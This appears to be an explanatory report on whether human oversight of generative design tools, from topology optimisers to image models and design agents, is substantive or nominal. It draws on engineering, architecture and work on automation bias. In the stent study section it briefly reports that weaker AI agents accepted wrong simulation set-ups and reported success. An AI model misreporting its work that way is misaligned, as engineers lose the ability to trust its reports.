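# Whether human oversight of generative design tools is meaningful or only nominal

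## What generative design tools do and where a person can intervene

Generative design tools are programs that produce candidate designs from goals, constraints, prompts or reference material. Engineers use them for machine parts, architects for building structures, and graphic designers for images, logos and interfaces. In *Are generative design tools creative?*, Peckham, Hicks and Goudswaard (2024) trace the idea to Mitchell's 1975 work on architecture and note that the field still has no agreed definition. They adopt a broad one that covers any computational approach that uses algorithms to generate designs.

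There is normally a person between a generative design tool and the finished product, and oversight is whatever that person does to direct, choose, change, check or refuse the tool's output. Some oversight is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but the result would be the same without it. Its opposite is substantive judgement, where someone who understands the design and could decide otherwise affects the result for reasons they can state. Telling the two apart in a given case requires knowing what the tool does and where a person can step in.

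### Optimisers and trained models

An optimiser starts from an engineering problem expressed as geometry and numbers. In Fusion, Autodesk's computer-aided design (CAD) program, the engineer marks the regions the part must keep, such as the faces around bolt holes, and the regions it must stay out of. Autodesk's *Generative design in Fusion 360 offers new ways to create and design* calls these preserve geometry and obstacle geometry, and also describes an optional starting shape that steers the result. The engineer then enters loads, supports, materials, manufacturing methods and a goal such as low weight or high stiffness. The software returns several shapes that meet the requirements.

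Create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* describes the computation in outline: the software finds material that carries little stress, removes it, and wraps a surface around the rest. Ryan McClelland, the NASA engineer in that article, adds that this is not generative AI in the sense in which a language model is. Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *MechFoundry*, spell out one such loop in full. On each pass their program computes how the part deforms, scores the design, works out how moving each bit of the surface would alter the score, and moves the surface a little in the direction that lowers it. The score has two terms:

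J = SE/SE₀ + penalty(V)

SE is the strain energy, the energy the part stores as it bends, and SE₀ is its value at the start. Under a fixed load, less strain energy means a stiffer part. The penalty rises steeply once the volume V passes a target. Given a rough table with fixed feet, a load on its top and a target of half the original volume, the loop carved four legs out of the underside in 101 passes over 4.0 minutes. Only the strain energy and the volume penalty guide the loop, so appearance and any load that nobody entered have no effect on the shape.

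Speed is a large part of the appeal of generative design tools. NASA's *Evolved Structures* (2024) compares designs for a bracket on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope. Two experts, a designer and an analyst, spent two days on theirs, while the software produced two designs in about an hour.

Developers build a trained model by fitting it to a large collection of images, drawings or 3D shapes. The model then turns a written prompt, a sketch or a reference picture into a new image, layout, drawing or 3D model. Peckham and colleagues used both kinds of tool to design a phone stand. They had to set up the geometry of the problem in Fusion, whereas they typed "mobile phone stand" into the image model DALL-E 3 and got a picture that applied "mobile" to the stand as well as to the phone. They place general-purpose models such as DALL-E 3 early in the design process, when people look for concepts,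 and specialist optimisers late, when an engineer settles the exact structure.

That border is shifting as Autodesk develops what it calls neural CAD, which GamesBeat's *Autodesk’s Neural CAD brings AI reasoning to design and engineering* describes as a trained model that works directly on the geometry in professional design files. Albright (2025), in *Autodesk Doubles Down on AI*, reported plans for it to make editable CAD parts from text prompts. Luo and colleagues point out that a generated shape resembles the object in the prompt, but nothing in its generation ensures that it carries its loads well.

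### Agents that carry out several steps

When used on its own, either kind of tool stops after each result and waits for a person. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps. As of 2026, agents often continue from one step to the next without waiting for a person.

Adobe's *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026) tells users to describe the outcome they want and leave the steps to the assistant, which works across Photoshop, Illustrator and Adobe's other programs. The Next Web's *Adobe’s new Firefly AI assistant* lists making vector variations of a logo among the assistant's tasks. Constantin's *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model* (2026) reports that by November the agent could show its plan before starting. Users can edit and approve the plan, or let the agent run without reviewing it. Adobe has also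 previewed agents that do recurring work in the background, including quality checks. Autodesk (2026) made its assistant generally available in Fusion and other products in September, and previewed a version that works across products and projects.

MechFoundry, an engineering research workflow, pauses at six approval gates, such as the choice of supports or materials, where either a person or an AI agent can respond. Luo and colleagues tested it on 50 objects, each described in a few words, with an agent responding at every gate. The agent decided how people would use each object, where to support it, how much load to apply and what material to give each part, taking an average of 6.5 minutes per object. Language models then graded the sessions.

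In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, using up to 15 simulations. The agent could set about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model and read the full results of each simulation before proposing new designs. No human intervened during a session. A person wrote the simulation set-up, and the team deliberately gave the agent no control over it because weaker models had accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

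### Six points at which a person can act

Saadi and Yang, in *Generative Design*, interviewed six designers who use optimisers. All six described defining the inputs, evaluating the results and repeating, selecting one result, and refining it. This report treats running the tool, evaluating the results and running it again as one step, generating, and adds verifying and signing off. A person can act at any of the six steps but doesn't have to. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute presents a framework for an older kind of image model that divides the work a little differently, into initializing, learning, constraining, creating, selecting and adapting. Either the human or the system can perform any of these.

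Two imaginary jobs illustrate the points. In the first, an engineer uses an optimiser to design a metal bracket that will hold a pump to the frame of a truck. In the second, someone in a ferry company's marketing office uses an image model to design the company's logo.

The user first sets the problem. A careful engineer enters loads for the truck braking, cornering and hitting potholes, whereas a careless one enters only the pump's weight and leaves the rest at the default. Autodesk advises users to build load cases from the motions involved. The careful engineer also keeps space clear for whatever has to pass or reach through. At NASA a designer may block out the path of a laser beam or room for a technician's hands, and one of Saadi and Yang's interviewees left clearance for a screwdriver. Autodesk calls these reserved spaces "obstacles" and warns that people often draw them too short.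 Some requirements cannot be entered directly. An interviewee whose tool accepted only static loads entered six at every hole to stand in for shocks and drops. For the logo, a careless brief might be only "Modern logo for a ferry company", while a careful one lists where the mark will appear (a hull, a ticket, a phone screen), whether it must work in one colour, and which rivals' marks to stay away from.

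A person decides when to stop a generative design tool and what to change before the next run. Broken shapes often result from the set-up. For example, Autodesk explains that an oversized obstacle can split the part into pieces. A careful engineer treats an odd result as a sign of a wrong input, finds the input and runs the study again. One of Saadi and Yang's designers did this 37 times. A less reassuring account from the same interviews describes a designer who had no idea why the tool sometimes returned a solid block and would "try decreasing some numbers". For images, *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) describes a tool that separates a broad search across different ideas from targeted work on the ones the user selects. Chatbots instead tend to return a finished picture straight away, and a careless user stops there.

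Selection means choosing one or more of a tool's outputs without changing them. In Autodesk's *Generative design workflow overview*, the last step is to explore the outcomes and identify the best. Saadi and Yang's designers brought a good deal to this step that the software lacked. One rejected a result because a narrow neck in the metal looked suspicious, and another chose a less efficient shape because it would be easier to manufacture. A careless engineer sorts the candidates by weight and takes the lightest. At the ferry company, a careful chooser returns to the brief and asks which candidates would still be recognizable as a ferry at the size of a fingernail, while a careless one takes the prettiest image on the screen.

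Refinement is changing an output after generation, either by editing it directly or by giving instructions aimed at particular features. "Drop the second wave and thicken the hull line" is refinement, whereas "Try again" just starts another round of generation. For the bracket, refinement can mean thickening an arm that looks weak, rebuilding a lumpy surface so that a machine can cut it, or moving metal from the middle to the edges. The optimiser's stress figures apply only to the old shape, so a careful engineer repeats the analysis afterwards rather than editing for looks and keeping the old figures.

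Acceptance means using an output as generated, or with changes that leave its main features intact. Recolouring the logo or rounding one corner of the bracket still counts. Selection and acceptance often occur together, as when someone picks one image out of twenty and uses it unchanged.

Verifying means testing the design against something other than the tool's own report. For the bracket, this is usually done with finite element analysis, which divides the part into small elements and computes the stress in each, perhaps followed by testing a prototype on a rig. A careful engineer works out the loads again from the truck's requirements, while a careless one just reads the safety factor off the results screen or repeats the analysis with the same loads. For the logo, verifying means searching the trade mark register, printing the logo in one colour at its smallest size, and checking the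 spelling slowly. A careless reviewer only glances at the logo on a large, bright monitor.

Using a generative design tool can change who verifies a design. NASA's *Evolved Structures* (2023) compares the agency's usual process with the new one. In the usual process, an analyst checks the designer's model against the requirements and a machinist evaluates the drawing. In the new process, the software generates the designs and checks them against the requirements and for fabrication, while the human engineer concentrates on the requirements. Inspection and qualification follow in both processes. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland says the computer now does what used to require back-and-forth between several people. NASA also puts the finished parts through its standard validation software, and McClelland says the algorithms "need a human eye" because they sometimes make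 structures too thin.

At sign-off, a named person takes responsibility for the design and releases it. Where the law requires a licensed engineer or architect, that person seals the document with a stamp and signature, and must first have had responsible charge of the work (called responsible control for architects), meaning enough control over it and knowledge of it. A logo needs no seal, but the company approves it and may later want copyright in it, which depends on authorship, meaning that a person must be the source of its expressive features. In both jobs, a careful approver knows which checks were done and can ask for more or refuse to approve the design, while a careless one approves it just because it is due.

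### Shaping a design and catching its faults

The phrase "meaningful oversight" conflates whether the person shaped the design with whether they would catch a fault in it.

Suppose the engineer ran twenty rounds, moved the bolt holes, chose a heavier candidate because the workshop could mill it, and thickened two of its arms. The bracket is largely that engineer's work. But the set-up left out the braking load, and the final analysis reused the same loads, so the bracket passes and then cracks on the road. Suppose instead that a colleague who had no part in the design checks the finished bracket before release. Without editing the design, the colleague works out the loads from the truck's requirements, finds the braking case missing and refuses to release the part. If the refusal sends the engineer back to the set-up, the colleague has changed the design, even though the engineer does the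 redesigning.

With the logo, too, how much a person shapes the design is separate from whether they check it for conflicts. A manager who picks one image out of forty and uses it unchanged has shaped very little of it, but may still search the trademark register and find a rival's logo with nearly the same wave. A designer may spend a week redrawing every letter and never search the register.

Psychologists have names for a typical failure in shaping a design and another in catching its errors. The first, design fixation, is staying close to the features of an example one has seen, including its flaws, when the task is to make something new. For example, after looking at forty generated waves, the ferry company's designer starts from a blank page and draws another wave. The second, automation bias, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or miss what it omits, when other evidence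 should have led to a different decision. For example, an engineer has the truck's braking figures on the desk but releases the bracket after seeing an acceptable safety factor on the screen.

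## The case that designers remain in control

Professional institutes, and some of the designers who use generative tools most, hold that the person using the tool still controls the design. The American Institute of Architects calls AI a "powerful tool that can amplify design excellence" in its *Position Statement* (AIA, 2026). The Royal Institute of British Architects similarly describes what AI offers "with professional expertise and oversight" (RIBA, 2025). On this view, however quickly the software draws, a person still wants the bracket or the museum, decides what would count as a good one, rejects the bad ones and is responsible for the one that gets built.

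### Setting the problem

An optimiser works only from what the engineer enters. Create contrasts generative design with older computational methods, in which software refines a shape somebody has already drawn. Generative design starts without a concept, so the part's purpose comes from the engineer's objectives and constraints.

Writing those constraints takes judgement, because the request that reaches the engineer is often vague. NASA engineer Ryan McClelland says in a NASA interview that requirements are sometimes "pretty informal", such as a request for a bracket or a mount. The engineer has to turn that into surfaces, forces and spaces the part must not occupy. In its slides, NASA calls this work "Prompt Engineering for Structures" and tells engineers to follow a written guide.

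The truck bracket shows how much can depend on the loads an engineer enters. Suppose the pump has a mass of 12 kg. An engineer who considers only its weight enters one downward force of about 118 newtons. An engineer who thinks about the road adds a forward force of 94 newtons for braking at 0.8 g, a sideways force for corners, and a downward force of 353 newtons for a pothole that jolts the pump at 3 g. In the first study, metal that resists a forward push doesn't improve the score, so the optimiser may well remove it. Only the second engineer's loads suit a truck, and with them the same software has to include some kind of brace.

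Other features depend much less directly on what the engineer enters:

| Feature of the bracket | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Position and size of the bolt holes | The engineer, who marks them as geometry to keep |
| Room for a spanner and a hose | The engineer, who reserves the space |
| The metal and the manufacturing method | The engineer, who selects both |
| Whether the part has to withstand braking | The engineer, who enters the load or leaves it out |
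| The balance between weight and stiffness | The engineer, through the goal and the limits |
| Number of arms, and where they branch | The optimiser |
| Route and thickness of each arm | The optimiser, within any minimum the engineer sets |
| Openings between the arms, and the curve of the surface | The optimiser |

The engineer specifies how the bracket must fit the truck and what it must withstand, and the optimiser generates most of its visible shape.

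An engineer who didn't know whether the bracket would have three arms or four didn't decide on three. A defender can still argue that the engineer controls the arms, because they follow from the loads and move when the engineer moves a load. But McClelland says the software finds designs "you would've never come up with". Quite different shapes can also score almost equally well, so an incidental factor such as the starting shape may determine the result. McClelland adds that "once you see them, they make sense", which better supports the defence. An engineer who can work out why each arm is there can approve or reject it for a reason. That is real judgement about the shape, but the engineer exercises it when evaluating the result. Setting the problem gives strong control over fit and strength, but much weaker control over form.

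With image models, the person often specifies far less. Patrik Schumacher runs Zaha Hadid Architects (ZHA), a London practice known for its flowing, curved buildings. Dezeen's *ZHA developing "most" projects using AI-generated images says Patrik Schumacher* reports that the prompts shown in a 2023 talk he gave included "Zaha Hadid eye level view, high quality". This prompt specifies a style and a viewpoint but leaves the plan, the structure and the number of floors to the model.

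In an interview with Kietzmann in *Ahead of the curve*, Schumacher says the key to creativity lies in the prompt. He also calls the available systems "very open-ended" and says that ZHA is building its own, based on the open-source image model Stable Diffusion, so that its architects can set parameters the output has to meet. RIBA Journal describes a practice that prefers Stable Diffusion because architects can feed in their own sketches and add further conditions. Both firms wanted tighter control than a written prompt gave them. The argument from problem-setting applies better to image tools once a designer constrains them with drawings and models.

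### Choosing among options that others drew

The head of a large practice doesn't draw every line of its buildings. Schumacher told the 2023 audience that working with an image model was "very similar to verbal-prompting teams". He would refer to earlier projects, talk through ideas and gesture, and the team would produce something for him to react to. Now he can do the same with Midjourney or DALL-E 2, or the team can do it for him. Dezeen reports that the studio takes 10 to 15 per cent of the images forward to 3D modelling, and that Schumacher claims authorship of the results "in terms of validating, selecting, elaborating".

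The argument is that if giving direction and choosing among proposals made someone the designer when junior staff did the drawing, they should also do so when software does the drawing. Both this comparison and the one with a camera, which matters mainly in copyright disputes, depend more on what the person does than on how the work is produced.

But besides drawing, a good assistant asks what the principal meant, remembers that the client dislikes atriums, and points out that the staircase doesn't reach the second floor. Some of the principal's control over a building comes from this help. A principal who gives the same directions to an image model loses the assistant's questions and objections, and has to replace them with checks or do without. The comparison also assumes that principals controlled what their assistants drew. Where principals only glanced at the drawings before approving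 them, oversight was nominal before the software arrived.

Schumacher would probably answer that he chooses by criteria the software doesn't supply. When Cortina Maruenda, de la Torre Fornés and Sánchez Zuriaga interviewed him for *In conversation with... Patrik Schumacher* (2026), they asked whether architects risk becoming spectators of what algorithms produce. He replied that architects manipulate and validate the outcomes, and that the criteria for "selecting and steering" are first of all the usual functional ones. He leaves technical performance to engineers and makes the architect responsible for how a building organises social life. That means asking which activities should be close together, whether people can find their way through a complicated interior, and whether they can tell by looking what a space is for.

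An architect who rejects a striking image because visitors would never find the entrance has exercised substantive judgement. But the interview is only one practitioner's account of how the work ought to go, and Schumacher has an interest in showing that designers remain in control, since his firm counts these images as its own work. He also told the 2023 audience that images could go to clients almost untouched: "You don't even have to do much, you show them raw". Those were early sketches, though, and he told Kietzmann that AI images had not yet influenced anything the firm had built.

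### Steering by repeated rounds

Choosing once from a page of images gives a designer little control over the result. Designers who defend these tools emphasize repetition more. Schumacher says the team at ZHA generates a series of images, freezes the parts it likes and generates again around them, so that "we can home in on something". The ferry company's designer could similarly keep the hull line from one candidate logo, ask for new waves, keep one of those, and then work on the lettering. After several rounds, the designer would have accepted the logo's features one at a time, in a combination that the opening prompt did not describe. The artist Jason Allen makes a similar argument for his claim to a prize-winning image, citing the hundreds of prompts he used.

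Engineers steer an optimiser by changing the problem it is given. If every candidate has a suspiciously narrow neck, the engineer can set a minimum thickness or look for a missing load, and the next candidates should come out differently. Human design has always worked in rounds too. When NASA gave a telescope bracket to a senior design engineer, McClelland ran the stress analysis himself and the design improved with iteration, according to NASA's slides. Software makes these rounds much faster. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware*, McClelland says human designers produce an iteration every week or two, if things go well, while the software produces about one a minute. A designer who once had time for only four versions can now be choosier, which is roughly what NASA has in mind when it describes a human designer who "collaborates to get ideal design".

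How much control designers gain from repeated rounds depends on what they carry from one round to the next. A designer who freezes part of an image or corrects a load carries a decision forward, while one who types "try again" thirty times carries nothing forward and has only drawn thirty samples and kept a favourite. A fast pace allows more rounds but leaves less time to examine each result. Nobody can study a stress plot properly in a minute, and many of the software's iterations will pass without anyone looking at them. A useful measure of control is therefore the number of rounds that began with a change the designer made for a reason, which can be far smaller than the total.

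### A named person answers for the design

Setting constraints, choosing and steering all shape a design, while accountability mainly affects whether anyone catches its faults. The software faces no consequences if a structure collapses, but a person who will have to answer for the collapse has a strong reason to look for weaknesses and normally has the authority to hold the design back.

Surveyors have made this argument more explicitly than designers have, although their work is mostly valuing and inspecting property. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust point out in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* that a surveyor who signs a report takes responsibility for it, which an AI system does not do. Claire Hookham, an associate professor at the University of the Built Environment, told RICS, the surveyors' professional body, that courts, regulators and clients are unlikely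 to accept "the AI made the mistake" as a defence.

The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC, 2026) issued the fullest statement from a design profession in April. It says that AI "does not replace the architect's duty of care, professional judgment, ethical responsibility, or accountability". The architect "remains responsible for validating information, exercising critical judgment" and protecting clients and the public. RAIC also says that people must review and verify AI-generated content, analysis and imagery before relying on it, and that architects should be open about AI where it contributes meaningfully to their work.

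Nearly all of this describes what RAIC requires or recommends. An architect remains responsible for validating information even if they never check it, and RAIC makes no claim about how often architects do. Its promises of further education and guidance suggest that it doesn't expect the duty alone to produce good practice.

The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design heating, ventilation, lighting and similar systems, published its position in November 2026. CIBSE says the statement champions innovation while reinforcing "professional accountability, human judgement and building safety". Traviss (2026), in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, describes it as covering the opportunities of AI alongside risks and safeguards. This statement, too, is about what the profession should uphold. CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE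 assembles AI working group to shape future of building services* reports that the working group behind the statement includes engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and representatives of AI start-ups. In March, FM Business Daily's *Shaping the future of building services in 2026* (2026) had called validation and accountability frameworks "essential" and reported that the group was still developing one.

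Other statements from the same circles go further and claim that oversight works. CIBSE Journal's *New training course* advertises lessons on keeping a human in the loop and presents this as a guarantee that professional expertise will stay at the centre of work done with AI. That guarantee holds only if the person in the loop uses that expertise. The young engineers in CIBSE Journal's *30 Under 30* call robust human oversight non-negotiable, which is a demand rather than a claim that it works. AIA predicts that the architect "will remain the professional of record", which concerns legal status, but it also makes a claim about results when it calls human oversight and accountability the critical factors that make AI "useful and less risky". Software companies, which have products to sell, argue along similar lines. Ponceot (2026), writing for the engineering software firm Aras, sets out five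 guardrails in *Why AI Still Needs Engineering Judgment*.

Surveying again has a more concrete version of the duty. Under the standard set out in RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, a surveyor must make a written decision about the reliability of any AI output that will materially affect the service. A written decision can still be perfunctory, but it gives a colleague or a court something to examine, which a general responsibility for the outcome does not. Licensing rules for engineers and architects matter for the same reason, because they can tie specific acts to a signature.

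### What would have to be true

Designers remain in control if removing their judgement would change what gets made and they could explain the difference. To control the design of a bracket, for example, an engineer must choose the loads and limits deliberately instead of accepting the defaults. The engineer must also know which requirements the software has no field for and address them some other way.

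To control the result by choosing among outputs, a designer needs candidates that differ in ways relevant to the brief and must be willing to reject all of them. Forty alternatives add no control if the designer would have accepted whichever image came first. The designer must also apply the reasons for a rejection to the next round, by adding a constraint, keeping a feature fixed or giving a more exact instruction.

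Accountability protects people only if the person who signs a design understands it, has time to check it by some means other than the tool's own report, and is free to refuse it without facing consequences they cannot bear. The prospect of blame must also lead that person to check the design, when it could instead lead them to buy more insurance or rely on the fact that everyone else uses the same software.

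Oversight requires designers who know enough to disagree with the tool, and the institutes worry about where the next generation will come from. RAIC says the profession must ensure that students and interns keep developing judgement through mentorship and practice. In a RIBA survey reported in CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), 61% agreed that AI will make it harder for early-career professionals to acquire essential skills and experience.

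## The case that oversight is mostly a formality

Sceptics can accept all of these conditions and still doubt that working designers often meet them. They argue that the person who approves a generated bracket rarely has the time or knowledge to find a reason to reject it, so it would have gone into production anyway. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), which deals with generated interfaces for high-stakes communication, describes the oversight in many deployed systems as a single review step or "a nominal approval interface". With this kind of oversight, people see little of what the system does and have little authority to intervene.

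The best-developed arguments that oversight is mostly a formality come from outside design. Ben Green writes about algorithms in government, and Madeleine Elish writes about accidents with automated machines. Some steps of their arguments don't apply to designing a bracket or a logo.

### A duty that people cannot reliably perform

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by public bodies, such as those that give some American judges a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can get round by adding an official who approves whatever the computer produces. Another 14 emphasise the official's discretion, but Green cites evidence that people are poor judges of when to use it, following bad algorithmic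 advice and rejecting good advice.

The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" human input, which comes close to substantive judgement. Under these policies, reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh other information. Green replies that authority is of little use to someone who can't tell when the algorithm is wrong. Explanations of an algorithm's output can even increase trust in its mistakes, and people still over-rely on it after training and explicit instructions to verify. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, yet they ask the same staff to catch its errors.

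Green concludes that these policies fail to help and also do harm. They give agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools and shift blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the employees who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

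The same sequence could happen in a design office. A firm announces that a qualified person will review every generated design. This reassures clients and directors, and the firm starts using the tool for work it would otherwise have done without it. More designs reach the reviewer, who has less time for each and can't assess them properly. When a faulty design gets through, the firm points to its policy and asks the reviewer for an explanation.

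Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government. But the claim that reviewers can't judge the output is weaker for engineering, because an engineer can put a bracket on a test rig, while a judge can't test a risk score's prediction of what a person will do before ruling. The manager can check some things about the ferry company's logo with a register search and a one-colour print, but can't test whether it is any good.

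### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the pilots, confused by contradictory warnings, failed to recover from a stall. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned, which left only the crew to blame. American news outlets focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could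 ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

Suppose the truck bracket cracks. The software company chose the optimiser's default settings and keeps its algorithm secret. A manager bought the program and promised the part by Friday. A colleague set up the study and left out the braking load. The engineer who signed had an hour to look at the results. The optimiser satisfied every load in the set-up, so it didn't malfunction. Investigators can point only to the missing load and the engineer's signature. For buildings, professional guidance also puts responsibility on the engineer. NCSEA's *Professional Practice*, from the American council of structural engineers' associations, says that using AI doesn't change licensed engineers' legal responsibilities and that they must validate all outputs.

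Whether the blame is unfair depends on what the signer could have done. An engineer who personally left out the braking load deserves it. Engineers can also refuse to sign, whereas the crew of Flight 447 had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame because months of inquiry had traced the fault to software by the time the press reported the story. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. If engineers investigate a structural failure slowly and in detail, the designer may be more likely than a pilot to see the blame spread fairly.

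Refusing to sign has consequences, though. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution*, a law firm's advice to designers, warns that rejecting widely accepted AI tools could lead to liability claims, and also that responsible charge rules out "rubber-stamping machine-generated outputs". Designers therefore have to use the tools and be able to vouch for the results. Meanwhile, Niknaz Aftahi, who runs a platform connecting building firms with software, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) that clients "want the contracts to be less expensive because of these tools".

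### How a fault gets past a careful person

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, as when an engineer has the braking figures on the desk but trusts the safety factor on the screen. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an engineer never thinks about braking because the program didn't flag it. Omission errors are especially dangerous with an optimiser, because it can't warn about a load that nobody entered.

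The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors, drawing on older work on aviation and monitoring, and finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. It also reports that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The professional institutes may therefore be right that people check a design more carefully when they must answer for it, but measuring the size of that effect would require counting the faults that design reviewers catch.

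As a design tool improves, its remaining faults can become harder to find. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told ASCE that if models become correct 98% of the time, the other 2% will be harder to identify and correct. At that rate, a reviewer would see on average 49 sound designs for every faulty one, and would have little reason to expect a fault in the next. But a batch of 40 independent designs would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55).

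Agents add another problem because they can ask for approval many times in one job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An engineer who opens the results before sketching the expected load paths has no sketch to compare them with and may struggle to imagine a different bracket, an effect related to design fixation.

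A drawing's polish can also hide its faults. A rough pencil sketch shows which parts the designer hasn't settled, but software gives every part of a generated drawing the same finish. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) warns that AI outputs can appear "coherent, authoritative, and professionally formatted" and still be wrong, and that engineers may over-rely on them under time or cost pressure. Alastair MacGregor of the engineering firm WSP told ASCE that output from a prompt "may look fantastic", but the engineer still has to stamp the drawings.

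There is some experimental evidence that pictures can distort engineering choices, though it concerns unusual shapes rather than polish. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, 2025) asked 156 students, including 29 drone pilots and hobbyists, to choose the best of several AI-generated drones. The students saw 3D renderings, performance figures or both, and chose most accurately when they saw only the figures. In the two-drone problem, more than a third of those who had picked the better drone from its figures switched to the more conventional-looking one after seeing the renderings.

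The switch may have been reasonable. Xu and colleagues judged the drones with a simulator, and they acknowledge that a rendering may reveal something the simulator missed, such as how easy a drone would be to maintain. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Detchprohm and colleagues in which the visual quality of a product image didn't change how well people thought the product would work. It is plausible that polish itself misleads design reviewers, but there is little evidence for it.

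Reviewers may also be unable to work out why a generated shape looks as it does. In a conventional frame of straight bars, an engineer can trace a force from one bar to the next by hand. In an optimised bracket, the arms curve, merge and change thickness, and the force has several routes. Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, used Autodesk Fusion to redesign the chassis of a small satellite. They call the process a black box, mainly because the algorithm is a commercial secret, and say this makes it harder for users to check the quality of the results. One design meant for 3D printing broke the limit they had set on overhanging surfaces, and they could only suggest that the arrangement of reserved spaces had left the software too little room.

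But they did notice the broken limit, and they repeated the stress analysis after editing the shape. An engineer can find out whether a part will hold without knowing how the software arrived at it. Without that knowledge, though, it is harder to guess where to look for a weakness, and that matters most when time is short.

### Forty candidates in an hour

If the optimiser returns 40 brackets and the engineer has an hour to choose one, that allows 90 seconds for each. Software can produce designs faster than that. Chahid and colleagues obtained more than 80 in under two hours. The times below are rough guesses for an experienced engineer with the model already open.

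| Check on one bracket | Does it fit into 90 seconds? |
|---|---|
| Read the weight and safety factor on the results screen | Yes |
| Confirm the metal and the manufacturing method | Yes |
| Turn the model round and look for a thin neck | Yes |
| Estimate the stress in the thinnest arm by hand | No, about five minutes |
| Check that a spanner can reach and turn every bolt | No, about ten minutes |
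| Repeat the finite element analysis with independent loads | No, an hour or more |
| Estimate how many years of vibration the part will survive | No, several hours |
| Test a prototype | No, days or weeks |

The checks that fit mostly involve reading the tool's own figures or looking at the shape. The hand estimate is the quickest one that could contradict those figures. If an arm is roughly a straight bar fixed at one end, the highest bending stress in it is

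σ = 6FL / (bt²)

where F is the force across the end, L is the arm's length, b its width and t its thickness in the direction of the force. Say one arm takes the whole 94-newton braking force and is 150 mm long, 12 mm wide and 6 mm thick. The stress comes to about 196 megapascals. A common aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, starts to deform permanently at around 275, so the margin is only 1.4, before anyone has considered fatigue. The sum is easy, but the engineer has to think of braking before doing it.

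A sensible engineer would spend 30 seconds on each of the 40 brackets, then split the remaining 40 minutes between two finalists, which leaves enough time for the hand estimate and the spanner check on each. This is a much better use of the hour than dividing it equally, but the quick pass still relies on the tool's figures. All 40 brackets also come from the same set-up, so if the braking load was left out, it is missing for all of them.

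Xu and colleagues found that students chose less accurately among 8 or 16 drones than between two. Chance explains part of that drop, since random guessing would be right half the time with two options and about 6% of the time with 16. The problems also differed in other ways. Still, the researchers recommend showing designers fewer options at once. MacGregor wants firms to plan for the time engineers need "to digest the solutions created".

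### Losing the skill to check

Even an unhurried reviewer needs to know what a bad bracket looks like, and people usually learn that by designing brackets. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Elish reports a suggestion that lack of practice contributed to the loss of Flight 447, whose two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft.

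Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, describes how automation could stop engineers from developing judgement. They develop it by following projects from the first calculations to construction and seeing what goes wrong. If a firm divides that work into small tasks and automates them, it still has its drawings, calculations and reports, but its engineers stop gaining experience. The loss doesn't show in any single project. Prevatt, who used a language model to help develop the essay, asks who will recognise a situation that falls outside the standard workflow.

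The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that firms "may be deskilling" their younger engineers if AI takes over work that graduates used to do. It recommends keeping such tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process themselves. It also suggests that a senior engineer review AI-designed structural elements to catch errors, but a firm that ignores the advice about juniors will eventually have no senior engineers who can do that review.

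*LEGOUI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which designers of software interfaces express similar worries about losing skills. But these are predictions and concerns, and neither Prevatt nor the Institution measured a loss of skill. Engineers went through comparable changes with calculators and finite element software, and some can still check a beam by hand.

### Handing the checks to software

The main reply to the sceptics is that people needn't do most of this checking themselves. A computer can repeat the stress analysis on all 40 brackets overnight, and code-checking software can compare a building with the rules in a design code, unaffected by fatigue or an attractive rendering. *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, calls validation the central challenge for AI-generated designs, but adds that they have the same validation requirements as conventional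 designs. An organisation that already tests thoroughly can put generated parts through the same process.

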